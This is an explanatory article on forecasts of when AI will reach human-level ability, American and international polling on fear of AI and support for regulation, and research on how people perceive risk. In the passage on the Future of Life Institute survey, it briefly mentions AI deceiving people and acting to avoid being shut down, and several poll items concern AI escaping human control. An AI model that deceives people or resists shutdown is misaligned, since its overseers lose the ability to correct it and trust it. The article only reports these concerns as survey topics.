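Analysts also make choices when they combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve through each person's three points, then merge the curves into one. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The mean is 50%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report 2047 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. The median is only 40%, and two of the three researchers think high-level machine intelligence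 probably won't exist by then. The 2047 headline comes from this kind of averaging.

Comparing surveys over time can mislead for a similar reason, since different people answer each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 date from a 2016 survey. But when the organisers went back to people who had answered in 2016, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so they had become more doubtful three years before the release of ChatGPT. The 2022 survey again gave a date of about 2060, but only a year later the date had dropped to 2047.

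Researchers did no better on a more specific question. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 of them when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one of the seven, on the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

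### The forecasts for 2026

The best current source is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it with 339 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd is a member, and his scoring and the institute's own reports allow a comparison with events:

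| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027? | 10% chance (experts) | It did so in 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% a year early |
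| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The software tasks are measured by how long they take a skilled person. The experts made that forecast in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, and a new model doubled that record before the survey closed.

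Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the reasons panellists gave in August and September 2025 for their answers to the Millennium question. The doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They thought AI could recombine known techniques but not invent the new concepts that such a problem needs. The optimists answered that mathematics is easy to check, which suits the way developers train AI, and that DeepMind had said it was close to solving one. The optimists were right, though many of the doubters were experienced and their argument was reasonable.

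The 10% was low partly because of the prize rules. Nobody can receive a Millennium prize until at least two years after publishing a solution, so many of the doubters thought a success by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Similar conditions affect Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof would not meet the first requirement, because Levent Alpöge guided the search.

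Hardly anyone foresaw how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did, citing a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd had given the Millennium question a 7% chance by December 2027. He says his early forecasts fell halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it because he could not tell which would last.

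Forecasts outside mathematics and programming have a more mixed record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that, for 2025, forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also discusses forecasts that were too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly automates AI research, seemed extreme to many readers at the time. Its creators estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

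Even forecasts only a few months ahead can be wrong or hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks already looked too cautious. The author had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided by the summer that this prediction had failed, and then found on a closer look that the answer was ambiguous.

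### What forecasters expect now

The panel's latest forecasts for AGI date from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

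The experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

The question also asks when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The Forecasting Research Institute misread the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress, but panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. The correction appears in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

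The panel's views have changed slowly. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. They gave those answers before the autumn's results in mathematics.

Several well-known people have given much earlier dates since then. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg's employer profits from excitement about AI, but in 2011, when there was far less money in it, he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*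 (2026). Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI, which he says must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Ege Erdil, a researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

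| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI can do the cognitive things people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 | Works for Google DeepMind |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | By about 2029 | Runs Google DeepMind |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Makes a podcast that is largely about AI |
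| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 | Co-founded a company that sells to AI developers |
| Ege Erdil | AI fully automates work | Median of 2040 | As above |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Varied |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Legg could be right about 2028 and Erdil about 2040, since a machine with ordinary human abilities might still be years away from doing everyone's job, including the physical ones. Patel's forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's. He expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030, while the typical expert on the panel thought it unlikely that AI would reach a lower standard by 2039. The panel might give earlier dates if the institute asked again now, but the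 autumn's proofs would have to change its views a great deal to close that gap.

Averaging the forecasts in the table would not help, because the forecasters are not a random sample. Adding two more founders of AI companies would make the average earlier without adding any evidence. The experts surveyed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* also disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, though nearly all thought its future capabilities highly uncertain. The spread of forecasts does rule out confidence in a distant date, since even the panel's cautious experts imply a chance of about one in five by 2039.

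AI may soon improve these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody knows yet how well they do on unusual questions, such as when superintelligence will arrive, where there are no past cases to learn from. Legg's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. If Minimal AGI hasn't arrived by then, that alone won't show that he was badly calibrated, because he left a 35% chance that it wouldn't.

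## How many people worry about AI overtaking humans, and what do they want done?

The public is about as divided as the forecasters over whether AI will overtake human intelligence, but people agree much more about what to do. In poll after poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and larger majorities want safety rules. The two questions are separate, because someone can expect superhuman AI and look forward to it, or think it will never exist and still want strict rules because of fraud or lost jobs.

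### Why the choice of sample matters

A poll of 1,000 people can represent a whole country only if the pollster chooses them well. The best method is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws people at random from the population. Quinnipiac University, for example, calls random telephone numbers. The Pew Research Center recruits people at random, mostly by writing to random addresses, and repeatedly surveys those who join its panel. The cheaper method is an opt-in panel, which anyone may join and which often pays its members a small amount.

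Pollsters of both kinds weight the answers. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for a difference that nobody has measured. For example, people who sign up to answer questions online may like technology more than other people do.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example of how opt-in polls can mislead. In one such poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own probability panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

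Careless answers alone could produce much of a gap like that. Suppose 3% of people hold a belief, and a fifth of an opt-in panel clicks "yes" or "no" at random to finish quickly. The poll would show about 12%, four times the true figure. If 64% of people held the belief, the same random clicking would lower the result only to about 61%. Opt-in polls are therefore more reliable for measuring broad majorities than rare or extreme opinions.

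Probability samples have problems too, mainly that most people ignore the letter or don't pick up the phone. The margin of error that pollsters publish, usually two to four percentage points, covers only the error from choosing people at random. A leading question can move the result by far more.

### Do people expect AI to surpass them?

In July 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,110 members of its opt-in panel whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same.

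About seven weeks earlier, a YouGov (2026) poll with The Economist had asked how AI's thinking and reasoning compare with those of humans. Only 17% rated AI as better, while 43% rated it as worse. The difference is more likely to come from the wording of the July question than from so many people changing their minds in seven weeks. That question mentioned the "average person", whom many Americans don't rate very highly. In July they also put AI ahead of Democrats by 13 points and ahead of Republicans by 15, and 52% thought it was better at thinking than Donald Trump. Some of these answers reflect dislike more than a judgment of thinking ability. But respondents also compared AI with themselves, and more put AI ahead than behind.

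Views also depended on the type of thinking. On questions of fact, 44% rated AI better than people and 18% rated it worse. The split was closer on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and on creativity more rated AI worse (37%) than better (25%).

None of this shows what people expect in the future. In a survey of 1,099 people that ran from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, first now and then a decade from now. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals:

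| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Each person rated a random 15 of the tasks, so about 750 people rated each one, and differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The increases for medicine and driving are probably real, but they are small for a decade, given that ten years before this poll AI could beat a champion at Go but couldn't write a coherent page.

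People may expect AI to level off, or they may have answered the second list much like the first because the two looked nearly identical. Either way, 61% of the same sample expected AI to affect society "a lot", so they don't think it has to beat professionals to matter.

Another opt-in poll seems at first to show that most Americans rule out superhuman AI. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the share who thought each of these outcomes was somewhat or very likely:

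| Outcome | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that people can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

These figures add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have thought outcomes likely that are hard to reconcile. At least 24% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control. At least 14% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass people and that it will destroy them.

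The second pair is consistent, because a weapon could kill everyone without being intelligent. The first pair is harder to reconcile. But people judged each outcome separately, and "somewhat likely" can mean little more than "I can imagine it". The 61% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans believe that AI will never overtake them.

A survey from three weeks earlier suggests the opposite. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of 2,000 adults expected superhuman AI within five years. In the full results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% thought somebody would develop it eventually, and 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it.

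Before answering, these respondents read a description of superhuman AI that included the names of companies that intend to build it and a statement that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This probably made superhuman AI sound more likely. If a paragraph of explanation or a change of wording can reverse a majority opinion, many people probably had no settled view.

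### How many people are afraid?

The most alarming recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September and based on a probability sample. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That makes 73%, but the wording covers even a small risk. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned about it.

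The figures are lower when people are asked whether they expect extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. At about the same time, an Economist/YouGov poll presented Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed.

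In the Yahoo poll, 53% thought AI would destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with Jain's 27%. The difference is too large to be explained by Jain's poll covering voters and Yahoo's covering all adults. The Yahoo poll included the claim in a list of plausible-sounding predictions, which may have encouraged people to agree with it. It is safe to conclude that most Americans take the danger seriously and that at least about a fifth think disaster is likely.

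When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 33% is the closest these polls come to measuring how many people mainly fear AI escaping human control, though others may share that fear but worry more about human misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

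People also worry about everyday harms. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of a probability panel, conducted from February to July 2026, about AI's effects over the next ten years. On privacy and data security, 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one. On jobs, the figures were 58% and 12%. Medical research was the exception, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

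Few people vote on any of this. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but didn't name it. Perhaps they think voting wouldn't help, or perhaps they don't believe their answer strongly enough to act on it.

### Has concern grown as AI has improved?

Pew has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The results appear in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the latest survey had 3,488 respondents:

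| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change in concern came in the first eight months of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Concern has hardly moved since then, although AI has improved greatly. The public seems to have reacted much more to AI's arrival in ordinary life than to its later advances. But more specific worries have grown. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

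Fear of extinction has also fluctuated. In 2023 YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By March 2025 the figure for AI had fallen to 37%, which the Future of Life Institute quotes in its report. YouGov later recorded a rise from that low.

Liberals account for the growth since 2023 in concern about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. The latest figures, from 2026, are 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

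On Pew's broader question, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A year later the figures were 56% and 49%. These are small differences by American standards. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the relative lack of polarisation was "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else. But the gap is growing and may not stay small.

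People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the United States, and 9% expected it to help. Heavy users were evenly split, with 29% expecting harm and 29% expecting help. This doesn't show that using AI reduces worry, since people who dislike AI have a good reason not to use it. Even among heavy users, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

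### What do people want done?

Polls on the speed of AI development agree unusually well. The latest is from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It surveyed a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarises the results. They are close to those in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and in The Economist's poll with YouGov:

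| Poll | When | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Probability | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | Opt-in | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | Probability | 64% | 27% | 8% |

On this question the opt-in poll is as good as the others, as expected for an opinion that most people hold. The three polls do differ on the gap between the parties. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Differences between the samples may explain part of that change. Republicans may also be following President Trump. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

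Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want anything from slightly stricter testing to a ban. When Quinnipiac offered four choices for what American AI companies should do, 47% of people chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News also found in September that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

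The Future of Life Institute's results from a year earlier look much more drastic. In its survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, including 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. On another question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, more than twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll.

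The two pollsters' results differ partly because they asked about different things. The institute described an AI far beyond the best humans, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which could include the ones people already use. Quinnipiac also made people choose between stopping and slowing down, while the institute let them support as many approaches as they liked, including conflicting ones. Among the institute's respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

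A poll's sponsor can also shape its results, even without dishonesty, by choosing what to ask and what to explain first. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Bryson Gillette carried out its survey. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports that voters prefer mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, also comes from an advocacy group. Quinnipiac University runs its own poll, and the Associated Press and CBS News are news organisations, so none of them is campaigning for a particular AI policy.

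The institute claims that better-informed people worry more, but it measured how informed people were with a quiz score that partly reflects worry. The quiz tested what respondents knew about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But some questions were about AI's ability to deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who already worried about AI were more likely to get those right.

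Independent polls support the advocates on the general question of whether AI needs more regulation. Annenberg found in June and July that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it had done too much. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

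That last question at least mentions a drawback, but most respondents wouldn't notice a slower AI industry. The choice would be harder if they had to give up something they want. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and a long pause could delay those cures. Pollsters seldom ask people to choose between a pause and earlier cures.

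Politicians mention competition with China more than any other drawback of slowing AI development, but it doesn't persuade many people. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll in which voters had to choose between the two. About eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred to move quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half thought the same of competing with China.

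People are much less sure who should be in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. So the public wants strong government control of AI, but many people don't trust the government to provide it.

### Are Americans typical?

British people have been more likely than Americans to expect machines to surpass them, at least when the question is about robots. In a 2023 YouGov tracking poll, 50% of the British public thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than people, and 19% thought they would not, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). In an older British YouGov poll, 21% thought robots had already overtaken humans, 38% thought they eventually would, and 20% doubted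 they ever would.

The one in five who thought robots were already more intelligent than humans may have had a calculator or a chess computer in mind. They can't have been picturing a machine that does everything better than a person, so "more intelligent than humans" probably meant something different to them than it does to an AI researcher. The word "robot" also makes it risky to compare these polls with the American ones.

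In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The United States and Italy were the most worried, at about 50%, and South Korea was the least, at 16%. A law that most Americans would welcome might therefore seem like an overreaction elsewhere, which would make it harder to agree on worldwide rules.

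### Are AI researchers less worried than the public?

In a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which received 4,260 responses, 3% of AI researchers said their greatest worry was a risk to humanity's existence. Compared with Quinnipiac's 73%, that figure makes researchers seem far out of step with the public, as if the public were panicky or the researchers complacent.

But the researchers had to pick one worry, while Quinnipiac's respondents only had to say how concerned they were about a particular one. The public's fear of AI itself also shrinks when people have to choose. Even with just two dangers to choose from, only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents put autonomous AI ahead of human misuse. If the researchers could have named every risk that concerned them, far more than 3% would probably have included extinction.

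The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked for probabilities instead of a single greatest worry, supports this. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it unlikely, but would still have good reason to choose "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll. But the typical researcher in 2023 would not have agreed with the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely. So the public is probably more pessimistic than researchers, but by much less than comparing 73% with 3% suggests.

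Working in the technology industry doesn't seem to make people much less worried. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that technology of any kind, not just AI, would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Most people who have worked in the industry are not AI researchers, and the two large surveys of researchers are too old to show how this year's advances have changed opinion in the field.

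## Why does unpredictability worry people, and is the worry reasonable?

Polls that offer people a list of dangers can show how many share a worry, but not why they have it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to explain in their own words. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. Those who saw high risks gave these main reasons:

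| Main reason | Share of those who see high risks |
|---|---|
| AI will erode human skills and connections | 27% |
| AI will make it harder to know what is true | 18% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for crime or other harm | 11% |

One man in his sixties wrote that AI would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes (both positive and negative)", and that laws to manage it would therefore come too late. This is a clear example of worry about unpredictability, but few people put that worry first. The 17% who named control make up only about 10% of all adults, and some of them probably meant other problems of control.

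Most of the other reasons don't depend on where research is heading. A teacher who thinks her pupils have stopped learning to solve problems would be just as worried if AI never improved again. Unpredictability is one of several reasons for concern, and not the most common.

### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied why people fear some dangers much more than the death toll seems to justify. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and professional risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the students and League members also thought nuclear power killed fewer people in a normal year than anything else on the list, so their ranking was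 not simply a mistake about the number of deaths.

The researchers also had people rate each hazard on nine qualities, which later work sorted into two groups, dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well. Nuclear power was at or near the extreme on all of these qualities.

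Advanced AI seems to fit this theory very well, since it is new, poorly understood even by its makers and, on some accounts, able to kill everyone, but the evidence is mixed. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), 300 Italian workers rated seven digital hazards, including malware, identity theft and generative AI. Generative AI was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown risk, yet the workers rated it and web browsing the least risky overall. For every hazard, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, while how unknown the hazard seemed made little difference.

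The researchers had described generative AI as software that makes text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. The workers were probably picturing a chatbot, so their low risk rating is weak evidence of how they would rate a superintelligence. The weak link between how unknown a hazard seemed and how risky they rated it is harder to attribute to that description, because the link was also weak for the other hazards.

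The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had criticised the theory on the same grounds. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that novelty matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the theory leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He estimated that it explains around 20%. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) lists the feeling that a technology tampers with nature among the factors the theory leaves out.

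A newer study seems to contradict him. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible hazards, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. The nine traditional qualities explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk.

Both figures can be right, because the 82% refers to the average rating of each hazard and the 20% to the ratings of individual people. Suppose a quarter of all the variation comes from differences between hazards, and the rest from differences between people. A theory that explains 82% of the variation between hazards and none of the variation between people explains about 20% of the total. Such a theory could explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why one person fears AI and her neighbour doesn't.

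Hussain and colleagues also found that dread and the unknown overlap. Whether a hazard was new, and whether the people exposed to it knew about it, were associated with dread at least as much as with the second group of qualities. They finished collecting their data in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so people's ratings of AI have probably changed since.

### Known and unknown odds

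Economists have a different explanation for why unpredictability bothers people. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many are red. A player who draws a red ball wins $100.

Most people choose to draw from the first urn, and they still do if the prize is for a black ball instead. No belief about the second urn can justify both choices, because a person would have to think it holds fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones, when it holds 100 balls in total. These players dislike not knowing the odds, whatever the odds turn out to be. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

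Unpredictability can make AI seem worse than a familiar danger that does as much harm. Roughly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and next year's figure will be similar. Superhuman AI has no such record, and informed people put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

But ambiguity aversion may not be a large part of the worry about AI. In 2018, Martin Kocher, Amrei Marie Lahno and Stefan Trautmann reported on experiments with more than 500 people. Players showed the usual aversion when they had a moderate chance of winning money, but when the bets involved losses or small chances, they were indifferent to unknown odds or even preferred them. A catastrophe caused by AI would be an enormous loss, and many people think it is unlikely.

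In Ellsberg's game, the preference for known odds is a mistake, at least for a player who may choose the winning colour. She can toss a coin to decide between red and black, which gives her exactly a 50% chance with the second urn, whatever is in it. In real life, avoiding unknown odds can be sensible, because the person offering the bet may have filled the urn. AI companies know much more about their systems than the public does. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish the figures for its sudden improvement in pretraining until about nine months after it began. The public also can't protect itself by tossing a coin, because it can't choose which side of the bet to take.

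### Control and trust

Unpredictability frightens people more when they doubt that anyone competent and well-meaning is in control. An airline passenger can't predict what the pilot will do in a storm, but he feels safe because he believes she knows how to fly and wants to land.

Psychologists usually count lack of control as part of dread, but it may be a separate reason for fear. *Public health crisis as a stress test* uses American survey data on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group of their own.

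The same concern appears in research on AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, asked 891 Germans about AI in medicine, hiring and lending. People felt little threat from medical AI that recognised an illness, predicted its course or recommended a treatment, but were more apprehensive about AI that chose the treatment by itself. The survey was done before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like an AI agent, but the distinction matters more now that agents act on their own for hours.

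Trust seems to matter too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that people see less risk in AI built for specific tasks when they trust it and are familiar with it. That could help explain the worry in the United States, where about three-quarters of people have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

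Sjöberg thinks researchers have studied the wrong kind of trust. In his work, trust in the organisations that manage a risk mattered much less than trust in the science. Someone can believe that an AI company is honest and still think that nobody understands what it is building. If he is right, friendlier executives won't reassure many people. Honesty might even alarm them, because the companies admit that they can't predict what their next models will be able to do.

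Brauner and colleagues also tested whether people see more risk in things they think are likely. They showed 1,100 Germans short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI improves our health", with each person rating 15 out of 71. Across the statements, they found no significant link between how likely and how risky people thought a development was. People seem to have judged risk mainly by how bad something would be. If so, better forecasts may not calm people much, even when the forecast is that a disaster is unlikely.

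In a later study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. They may understand the dangers better, or they may fit a pattern Sjöberg found, in which experts judge most risks much as the public does but rate the risks they are responsible for managing as far smaller. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

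### Do warnings change people's minds?

Some critics think talk of human extinction does harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake videos. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about present harms.

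Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, five about present harms or five about benefits, or to read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of people who read nothing. The earlier results come from the first experiment (top two rows) and the second (bottom two):

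| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
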